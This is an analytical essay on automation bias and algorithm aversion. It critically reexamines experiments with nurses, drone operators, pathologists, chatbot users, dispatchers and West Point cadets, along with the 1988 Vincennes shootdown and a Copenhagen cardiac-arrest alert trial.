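The experiments with pilots and engineering students used older kinds of automation, and a person steered the Georgia Tech robot. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the largest such experiment with a predictive algorithm in a medical setting, by Morey, Rayo and Woods. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten patients on a remote-monitoring display and rated their own concern about each patient from 0 to 10. The display always showed the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details.

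The researchers compared four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations marking relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance worsened by more than 100%, even when the annotations beside the prediction did not support it. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

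Performance could fall by more than 100% because the researchers measured it from participants' ratings of concern rather than the share of correct answers, which cannot fall by more than 100%. They counted higher concern for emergency patients and lower concern for the others as better performance. The university's account doesn't give the formula, but one possible measure is the gap between the two ratings. In an invented example, unaided nurses give emergency patients an average of 7 and stable patients an average of 3, a gap of 4 points. If misleading predictions bring both averages to 5, the gap disappears and performance has fallen by 100%. If emergency patients instead receive 4.5 and stable patients 5, the nurses are slightly more worried about the stable patients, the gap is −0.5, and performance has fallen by 112.5%.

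The figure could also describe an increase in error. A nurse who rates an emergency at 7 is 3 points short of the maximum, and one who rates it at 3.5 is 6.5 points short, so the second error is about 117% larger. Under either reading, the percentage measures a change from unaided performance. It doesn't mean that every nurse made the wrong decision, and it applies only to cases where the algorithm was most misleading.

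If the tool produced either a gain of 55% or a loss of 100% in every case, it would improve average performance as long as the losses made up less than about 35% of cases. A hospital should accept a much smaller share if the errors are missed emergencies, which usually do more harm than needless checks.

Some participants in the study probably showed strong automation bias, since the contrary data were on the same screen and the annotations drew attention to them. But the account includes no record of what participants looked at, and others may have read only the red bar, which would be weak bias. The 12 licensed nurses are also too few to show how experienced staff would behave, although the researchers adjusted for clinical experience.

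This result seems to conflict with Skitka's written scenarios, in which students gave the computer and the gauges equal weight once they could see both. The reason may be that people give less weight to evidence they have to interpret than to a number they don't, even when both are equally visible. Skitka's gauges showed directly that engine 2 was failing, and she stated how far to trust them. The nursing students had to work out what a set of vital signs implied, while the algorithm gave them a finished answer.

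### Giving up a correct memory

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), the evidence against a robot's advice was the participants' own memory. Participants played a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. The robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

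The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. The researchers gave them no feedback on accuracy and reminded them that errors could kill children.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
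| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The final accuracy figure for the second experiment looks too low. People who reversed 67.3% of their answers at random would have ended with about 45% correct. Holbrook and colleagues also report that participants were less likely to reverse correct answers than wrong ones, which should have kept accuracy above that level. Even if accuracy fell only to 45%, though, the robot's disagreement would have seriously harmed participants' performance.

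The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized machine and a projection had equivalent effects. In the second, participants changed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

It is less clear that the participants were biased. They could not look at the symbols again and had to rely on their memory of seeing them for about two-thirds of a second. Their average confidence in their first answer was about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. If they reasonably thought that the robot was better at recognising images, switching was sensible.

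Participants would have found it difficult to recognise a robot as faulty because it disagreed half the time, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have done so. If a participant is right 72% of the time, the robot is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they would disagree in about 37% of trials, or between four and five out of 12. A random robot would disagree in about six, a difference nobody could reliably detect in so short a session.

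Participants in the experiment had only the robot's introduction of itself and its manner as evidence of its competence, yet they usually changed their decisions when it disagreed. Its agreement raised their confidence by about 16 points, although it was no more informative than a coin toss. An operator who asks a system to confirm her judgment may therefore become more certain without becoming more accurate.

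People may be less willing to defer when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand right and wrong. None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. Holbrook's participants had to decide whether to kill, but the robot advised them on what an image had shown, which they may have thought a machine could do well. However, the field study relied on participants' written reasons, and people who have followed a machine blindly may not describe it that way.

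### Telling the mechanisms apart

Four explanations recur in these studies. People may not look at the contrary evidence, may doubt their own perception, may reinterpret the evidence to fit the advice, or may feel that the decision is now the machine's responsibility. Each could lead the tunnel operator to give the same wrong order, so experiments must measure something besides the order to tell them apart.

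The life-support experiments provide the best evidence on whether people check the available information, because their logs recorded what each student opened. Incomplete checking accounted for seven of 18 errors in the first experiment and six of 11 in the second. But operators may still make the mistake after opening the right camera view, so making the evidence easier to find would help only some of them.

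Participants' doubt about their own perception best explains Holbrook's results. In the first experiment, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Changing their answer did not make them more certain, so many seem to have followed the robot while unsure that it was right. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. In 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues found a similar expectation with older automation, as most participants predicted that an automated aid would greatly outperform a human one.

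Self-doubt explains much less in Skitka's flight task, where students knew the gauges were always right and only had to read them. It also fits poorly with the behavior of Klingbeil's players, who followed an AI's advice to cooperate after judging that their partner was very likely to let them down.

Direct evidence of reinterpretation is scarcer. The pilots who remembered cues that had not been there and the students who reported a normal nitrogen flow all described situations that matched what the machine had indicated. Manzey and colleagues attribute the students' errors to inattention. They think a biased reading is unlikely because the evidence was unambiguous and the students spent no extra time on it. But inattention alone doesn't explain why three of the students gave the same wrong answer. They may have filled the gap with what the diagnosis led them to expect, either when they looked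 or when the researchers questioned them. Asking people to write down each reading before they see the advice would help distinguish distorted perception from distorted memory.

Evidence on responsibility comes mainly from questionnaires. Skitka asked her students how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. The answers had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of wrong recommendations they followed, where 1 would be a perfect match. The belief that the aid made them more accurate had a correlation of 0.59. Students who thought that the aid gave wrong directions more often made fewer errors, as one would expect if trust matters. (Skitka's discussion describes this relationship the other way round, but her figures don't support that reading.)

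These correlations cannot establish the cause, because the students answered after the task. Someone who had followed the aid all session might well say that it had taken over the job. The same problem affects Holbrook's finding that people who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more, since they also gave their ratings afterwards.

The 1998 cockpit study is the only one of these experiments that tried to change people's sense of responsibility. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots more accountable for their performance than others, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable and checked more because they were already careful people.

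## How time pressure, stress and complexity change deference

An emergency changes time pressure, acute stress, task complexity and the stakes all at once, and some of these may make people more willing to follow a machine's recommendation while others make them less willing. Time pressure is a shortage of time to decide. Acute stress is a brief, intense mental and physical reaction to the event. Task complexity depends on how many things a person must take into account and how they interact. The stakes are the harm that a wrong choice could do.

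A tunnel operator can face time pressure, complexity, high stakes or stress without the others. A timed drill puts her under time pressure with nothing at stake. Planning a month of lane closures is complex but unhurried, while a single burning lorry may be a simple problem with very high stakes. A novice and a veteran facing the same fire and deadline may feel very different levels of stress.

Time pressure, stress and complexity could plausibly increase or decrease deference. A short deadline leaves less time to look at the cameras, which should increase deference. A complicated incident might make the operator want help, or convince her that the software has missed something. The robot evacuation study exposed every participant to smoke and an alarm together, so it can't show which feature of an emergency mattered. Studies that vary one factor at a time are more useful here, but there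 are few.

### Ten seconds to judge a tissue sample

*Stuck on Suggestions* gives the full results of Rosbach's pathology experiment, in which experts overturned 38 correct judgments in favour of wrong AI advice. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image. They judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

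The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a sample needs that share of tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. By this standard, experts abandoned correct judgments equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) under each condition.

These equal counts are weaker evidence than they look. An expert could overturn a correct judgment only if her first estimate was right and the AI was wrong. Unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown, so there may have been fewer correct ones to overturn, and 19 errors would then be a higher rate. Some experts may also have changed their minds during the two weeks for reasons unrelated to the AI.

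When experts gave up a correct judgment, their new estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But this comparison rests on 19 errors in each condition, and the errors varied widely in size. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference at about 1.3 times its standard error, below the ratio of about two that researchers usually look for before ruling out chance. The researchers reported the difference descriptively and did not test it statistically.

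The researchers tested how heavily the experts relied on the AI. Their measure, a variant of the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a difference that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. This measure ignores the direction in which an expert's estimate moved, so the researchers also ran a regression that accounts for it. In the regression, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

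Part of that shift could be a statistical artefact. An expert's estimate and a reasonably accurate AI prediction for the same image will tend to agree even if she never sees the prediction. If hurrying makes her first estimate more erratic, it will predict her second less well, and the regression will give more weight to the AI even though the AI's influence on her hasn't changed.

The experts were more accurate on average with the AI, so relying on it was not clearly a mistake. At their own pace, their average error was 13.6 percentage points without the AI and 11.7 with it. Under the countdown, it was 15.3 without the AI and 12.2 with it. Hurried experts with the AI therefore did slightly better on average than unhurried experts without it.

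### Thirty seconds and a chatbot

In the pathology experiment, the AI's prediction was always on the screen. Chatbot users must decide whether to consult the AI as well as whether to follow its answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied both decisions in experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

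The participants answered an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some questions correctly and to state the tempting wrong answer confidently for others.

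The first experiment was held in a laboratory with 359 participants, two-thirds of whom had access to the chatbot. They opened it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The second figure overstates the harm, partly because it covers only the questions on which people opened the chat. Across all the questions where the chatbot was set to err, people gave its wrong answer about 42% of the time. Many of them would also have made a mistake alone, since people without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Accuracy fell to 31.5% when a faulty chatbot was available. That drop of about 14 percentage points is a better estimate of the harm than the follow rate, which doesn't separate deference to the chatbot from agreement with it.

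The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half its answers were wrong. Those with access rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without.

The second experiment tested time pressure. Shaw and Nave gave 228 participants 30 seconds for each question and 257 participants unlimited time. Participants could use the chatbot on every question except one. The time limit cut accuracy on that question from 46.9% to 32.6%, so it did make answering harder. But it did not make people follow wrong advice more often. They followed it 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. The rate for right advice fell more, from 80.3% to 67.4%, though the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

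In the opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) gives the public a very different version of this result, writing that the 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that users would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. Shaw and Nave got this figure by pooling their experiments and sorting every case where someone had opened the chat and received a wrong answer. In this table, the figures for people without the limit are approximate, worked back from the changes the researchers report.

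| Response to a wrong answer from the chatbot | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the chatbot's answer | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

The odds compare only the first two rows. They rise from about 76 to 18, or roughly 4 to 1, to about 80 to 6, or roughly 13 to 1. That is a threefold increase, but the share of people who followed the chatbot grew by only about four percentage points. Most of the change comes from people who rejected the wrong answer and then failed to find the right one in time. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. (The 80% is higher than the follow rate of 72.3% in the main analysis, perhaps because the two analyses treat unanswered questions differently.)

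The time limit did make the chatbot more valuable. Shaw and Nave compared participants who used it at least twice with those who used it once or never. Without a limit, the frequent users got 80.0% of questions right when the chatbot was accurate and 20.4% when it was faulty. If it was accurate half the time, they averaged about 50%, close to the 51.5% scored by the others. With the limit, the frequent users averaged about 42% and the others 34%. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, one would expect this result if a deadline worsens people's own judgment but not the chatbot's accuracy, in which case they should defer more.

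Earlier research on time pressure is also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites Rice and colleagues (2008), who found more dependence on automation under time constraints, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found less.

One reason for the disagreement may be that a deadline can shorten different parts of a decision. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, summarise studies in which people relied more on an AI when they had little time to observe the situation before it gave advice. Other studies found that enough time after the advice helped people evaluate it and made blind adherence less common. If the tunnel operator has 40 seconds, she may do better with 15 seconds at the cameras before the recommendation appears than with all 40 after it. An experiment with a single countdown for the whole task, like the Wharton one, can't test this.

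### When more depends on the answer

High stakes could make people check a machine's advice more carefully. The third Wharton experiment partly supports this. Half of its 450 online participants received 20 cents for each correct answer and an entry in a $20 lottery, and they learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed 92.2% of its right answers, compared with 87.6%. The incentives and feedback therefore made people better at telling good advice from bad.

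Even so, they followed wrong advice in more than half the cases. We also can't tell whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people received both. Feedback could explain most of the effect, since someone who learns that she has just copied a wrong answer has good reason to check the next one, however much money is at stake. A tunnel operator rarely gets such feedback during a fire. If she follows advice to send drivers to a blocked exit, they will already be there by the time she learns of the mistake.

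In Holbrook's drone experiments, the imagined stakes were children's lives, yet participants reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with. According to Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI*, Holbrook said participants had genuinely wanted to be right and not harm innocent people. If so, caring about the outcome was not enough to prevent deference. But every participant faced the same imagined consequences, so the experiments can't show whether people would have deferred more or less if little had been at stake.

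Higher stakes also change what the operator ought to do. If the tunnel is full of school buses and a missed fire is twice as bad as usual, the probability of fire at which she should evacuate falls from about 2% to about 1%. She should obey some alarms she would rightly have ignored on another day. An experiment that finds more compliance at higher stakes therefore doesn't show more bias unless it accounts for this shift.

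### Dispatchers and difficult calls

*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) analyses how emergency medical dispatchers used an automatic system for assigning ambulances. They tended to use it less for more complex events, choosing ambulances manually instead, though the researchers point out that organisations introduce such systems largely to help with complex situations.

This would count as algorithm aversion only if the system was at least as reliable as the dispatchers in the complex cases, and it may not have been. A caller might mention that a bridge is closed or that a second car has gone into the river, and a system that works from distances and vehicle types could miss the significance of these "broken legs", to use Meehl's term.

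Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of every 100 events are simple. The system picks the best ambulance in 95% of simple events and 70% of complex ones, while dispatchers pick it in 90% and 80%. Following the system every time gives the best choice in 90 events, and ignoring it every time gives 88. Dispatchers who follow it in simple events and decide for themselves in complex ones reach 92. But if the system were right in 85% of complex events, following it every time would give 93, one more than the mixed approach. Dispatchers using the mixed approach behave the same way in both cases, so judging whether it was a good choice requires comparing outcomes.

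Complex calls may also be more urgent and more serious than simple ones. A large crash, for example, involves more casualties as well as more vehicles. This makes it harder to attribute the dispatchers' behaviour to complexity alone than it would be in an experiment that varied only complexity.

In other work, complexity appears to increase deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites Lyell and colleagues, who suggest that automation bias may depend partly on how complex it is to verify the machine's output. Advice can be easy to judge even in a complicated situation, as when a dispatcher hears about the closed bridge and sees that the recommended ambulance would have to cross it. If checking the advice means repeating a long calculation, a person may accept it because she has no practical alternative. Dispatchers did have an alternative, because they could still assign ambulances manually.

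An older finding helps connect these results. Lee and Moray (1992), also cited in the pathology paper, found that people tend to follow automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. A deadline lowers the operator's confidence in her own judgment but gives her no reason to doubt the software. An unfamiliar, complicated incident may make her doubt both, and she will take over if she thinks the software will perform worse than she will.

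*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaborative Decision-Making in Emergencies* (*Human Factors*, 2026) proposes a "Relative Advantage Theory" to explain how people make decisions with AI systems in emergencies. The paper describes its evidence as initial and consistent with the theory's core assumptions. The same evidence may fit rival theories equally well, and Lee and Moray's account is an obvious rival. A demanding test would vary a person's ability and the machine's reliability separately, under both calm and urgent conditions.

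### What stress does to a trained response

Acute stress has the weakest evidence of the four. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States about their use of technology and views on AI. They explain that the effect of stress depends on whether clinicians believe they can meet the demands of the situation. Those who do may become more attentive and physically capable, while those who don't tend to remember less and organise the task badly.

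LeBlanc and colleagues tested paramedics in a high-stress simulation of a cardiac emergency. The paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance and communication got worse, and they recalled less about the case. Clinicians whom Hou and colleagues interviewed similarly spoke of "falling to the level of training".

The simulation tested performance, not reactions to an AI adviser, so its relevance to deference has to be inferred. It suggests that people under stress can still do what they have practised but not what they would have to improvise. If the tunnel operator has always accepted the recommended exit in drills, she will probably accept it in a real fire and forget to look at the camera. If she has practised checking the camera first, she may still do so. Stress could therefore increase deference in one control room and leave it unchanged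 in another with the same software.

Stress could even reduce deference. Hou and colleagues note that it can lead people to reject correct solutions or delay decisions, and that workers in medical emergencies often disregard tools they find cumbersome or don't trust. Participants in experiments are usually shown the advice, but a paramedic treating a patient may never look at it.

### How far a countdown resembles an emergency

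| Factor | Where it varied | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | *Stuck on Suggestions*; the second experiment by Shaw and Nave | Somewhat more weight on AI advice among pathology experts, but no clear rise in either study in how often people followed wrong advice |
| Acute stress | LeBlanc's simulation, described by Hou and colleagues | Unknown for deference |
| Task complexity | *Between Compliance and Complexity* | Less use of the system in complex events |
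| Stakes | The third experiment by Shaw and Nave, combined with feedback | Less following of wrong advice and slightly more of right advice |

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that emergencies make people defer more. It is strongest for time pressure, but the increase in deference in the pathology experiment was small and may be partly an artefact. The effect of stakes can't be separated from that of feedback, and the finding on complexity concerns how often dispatchers used a system, not whether they believed it once they had consulted it.

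A countdown reproduces reasonably well how little time people have to check advice in an emergency, but it reproduces much less of the rest. The pathology researchers acknowledge that time pressure in their field normally comes from a pile of waiting specimens, and that their experiment captured only the time-related part of clinical stress. Participants in both countdown experiments also knew exactly how long they had, and a mistake on one image or puzzle had no effect on the next. The tunnel operator may not know whether she has forty seconds or four minutes. If she sends drivers the wrong way, she has to make her next decision in a worse situation, and she may be reluctant to admit the mistake.

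These differences could make real emergencies go better or worse than the laboratory results suggest. An operator with lives at stake may check the advice more carefully than someone solving puzzles for 20 cents, or she may be too frightened to check it at all. Among the people studied, the dispatchers do the work most like hers, and they used the machine less as their cases became harder. An organisation that buys software for crises should therefore find out whether its staff still use it during a crisis and, if they don't, whether they are right not to.

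## Rejecting correct advice, and the effect of experience and training

Ignoring an advisory system shows algorithm aversion only if the system is at least as reliable as whatever the person relies on instead. Suppose the tunnel operator hears the fire alarm and keeps the tunnel open. If she knows that a crew has disconnected the northern sensors, her distrust is justified, because her cameras are the better guide while the sensors are off. If the alarm is reliable, but she would also have ignored the same warning from a patrolman with the same record, she is probably too confident in her own judgment rather than averse to algorithms.

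Repeated false alarms can also make her stop responding. On quiet nights about 21 in 22 of her alarms are false, yet each one justifies an evacuation if missing a fire is 50 times as bad as evacuating needlessly. After clearing the tunnel for twenty false alarms in a row, she may decide to ignore the next. This doesn't require a dislike of algorithms, since she would treat a patrolman who raised as many false alarms the same way. But such a run is weaker evidence of a fault than she may think, because an alarm that works exactly as designed has about a 40% chance of producing one.

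### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles. In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives a different account.

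The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that military aircraft also used. As it flew out over the water, an operator on the ship labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Aegis was receiving the Mode III code 6760 from the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radio queries about identity. Airliners use Mode III, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes did too, so the signal didn't prove that the aircraft was civilian.

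About three minutes after take-off, the sailor supervising identification saw a different code on a separate control unit. The code was in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and the crew associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced a possible F-14. The investigators concluded that he had matched the code to the wrong aircraft. He had selected the airliner on his console, but the control unit had to be adjusted by hand, and he left it querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could have allowed a reply from a military aircraft on the ground to reach the ship.

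As the airliner came within about 15 nautical miles, another sailor, the tactical information coordinator, began to report that it was descending. The ship's data tapes show that the airliner climbed throughout the flight.

| | Aegis data at missile launch | The ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
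| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Aircraft type | None of its own; the crew had entered "F-14" | F-14 |

Some operators used the correct figures in their radio warnings to the aircraft, giving its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. But the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, could not show altitude, and his air-warfare adviser did not check the small readout on his own console. The adviser told the investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers, in turn, relied on the adviser. He was still directing the gun battle, and he had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

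The investigation therefore contradicts Kahn and colleagues on whether Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to distinguish types of aircraft. It displayed an accurate altitude and transponder code but did not identify the contact as an airliner, so the crew had no such advice to reject. Kahn and colleagues' account seems to be a stronger version of a claim in an earlier report they cite, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. That report also states that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft, but adds only that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information".

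Nothing in the investigation suggests that anyone on the ship distrusted Aegis. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the coordinator's mistake might be "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of what is happening unconsciously changes the evidence to fit. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and others took it for altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers himself. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, so he may have been remembering its fall.

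The officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it may have been pivotal, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and not answering warnings. Another American ship, USS *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled judging it to be a commercial flight, and their captain considered it no threat. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not flying towards the *Sides* and his ship was not in the gun battle.

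Crowe initially repeated the crew's mistake in public, announcing that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. After the inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, the newspaper reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe suggested showing on the large screens whether a contact was ascending or descending, which would have given Rogers the fact he was missing. Teaching the crew to trust Aegis more would have helped little, because they thought they were already reporting what it showed.

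### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A randomised trial in Denmark provides better evidence on whether people reject good advice, and it tested machine learning instead of older automation. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a set threshold, the trial randomised whether the software showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert or recorded the alert without showing it.

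Dispatchers could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they had instructions to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. The researchers later used a national registry to identify the patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest, and analysed 654 of these cases.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
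| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Calls in which the dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet the model detected 85.0% of all 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The dispatchers' record was not unusual, since the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of arrests outside hospital go unrecognised during the first emergency call.

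The alerts had less room to help than those figures suggest. They could only help with patients the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without seeing an alert. The researchers sized the trial assuming a 10-point difference, but even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the alerts' effect from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. The trial therefore can't rule out that the alerts achieved much of the possible benefit.

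But dispatchers missed 22 arrests in the group assigned to see alerts, and the alerts did not make them faster. They recognised an arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after one the software hid. Most seem to have kept questioning the caller until they were satisfied.

The dispatchers had some reason to be cautious, because 82% of the alerts were false. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the tool also did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers could not see what had triggered an alert. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have taught the dispatchers more about the tool. They also warn that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on calls where the alert was hidden, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. False alerts may have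 made dispatchers less willing to respond, but this is a guess, because the researchers did not report whether responses declined during the trial.

Whether the dispatchers were wrong to ignore alerts depends on what would have changed if they had obeyed. They had already sent a full cardiac arrest response in nearly two-thirds of the false-alert cases, so obeying those alerts would not have added a response. If they had obeyed every alert in both groups, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses to people whose hearts had not stopped. That is about 28 needless responses for each additional arrest recognised. By the threshold rule, dispatchers should obey if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as bad as a needless response.

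That seems likely when a life may depend on immediate CPR, and the extra responses would have increased emergency ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%. On this estimate, the dispatchers were probably too reluctant to follow the model. But the estimate is rough, because some patients whose arrests went unrecognised may have received a fast ambulance anyway, recognition does not guarantee survival, and a needless trip may delay an ambulance for someone else. The trial also didn't test a human adviser with the same rate of false alarms, so it can't show whether dispatchers objected to the algorithm in particular.

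### Experience with AI

People's errors may depend on how much they know about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with the aircraft-identification task that Kahn later used at West Point. The 9,000 participants came from the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, though the Chinese and Russian samples included only people in cities. The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience.

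Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. People with somewhat more knowledge, though still little, tended towards automation bias, and this tendency levelled off among those with the strongest backgrounds. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds in a control room, a tunnel operator could be at greater risk of following wrong advice after a short introduction to AI than before it.

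However, experts could still be following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, so the levelling off does not show that they are well calibrated. The survey also provides little evidence about people with real technical knowledge. According to the West Point paper, only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so high scores came mainly from familiarity and practical experience. Other differences between novices and experts might also explain part of the curve, because the researchers could not assign people a background in AI.

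Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's stated competence affected the results, as did background. A person's place on the curve therefore poorly predicts what they will do with a particular system.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from the nine-country survey. To make the groups similar, they chose members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant did ten rounds of the aircraft task and received a recommendation in most of them.

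The cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than the public in both sets of switch rates the paper gives. The rates were 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in its summary tables, and 6.5% and 11.6% in its main comparison. The cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often, at an adjusted rate of 8.3% compared with 18.2% for the public.

Cadets also responded more than the public to what they were told about the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Both groups switched slightly more often for AI than for a human analyst (6.5% and 6.1% for cadets, 12.1% and 11.1% for the public), but these differences could be due to chance. Any reluctance to accept correct advice in this experiment therefore doesn't seem to reflect a particular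 dislike of algorithms.

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. By their count, cadets rejected it in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. But the public's figure seems to include people who had been right from the start, and the cadets' figure may have the same flaw. It is based on 516 trials, close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, about 519.

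A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If half the advice was correct and participants' first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), about 199 of the cadets' 229 supposed rejections would have come from people who already agreed with the AI. The other 30 would be real rejections, about half of the 59 opportunities to correct a mistake. For the public, the same calculation gives 304 real rejections out of 382 opportunities, or about 80%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not. But the cadets may have been much more willing than the public to accept correct advice, and the published comparison would not show this difference.

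The practice scores could also explain why the public switched more often. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. In the analysis of wrong advice, the cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy.

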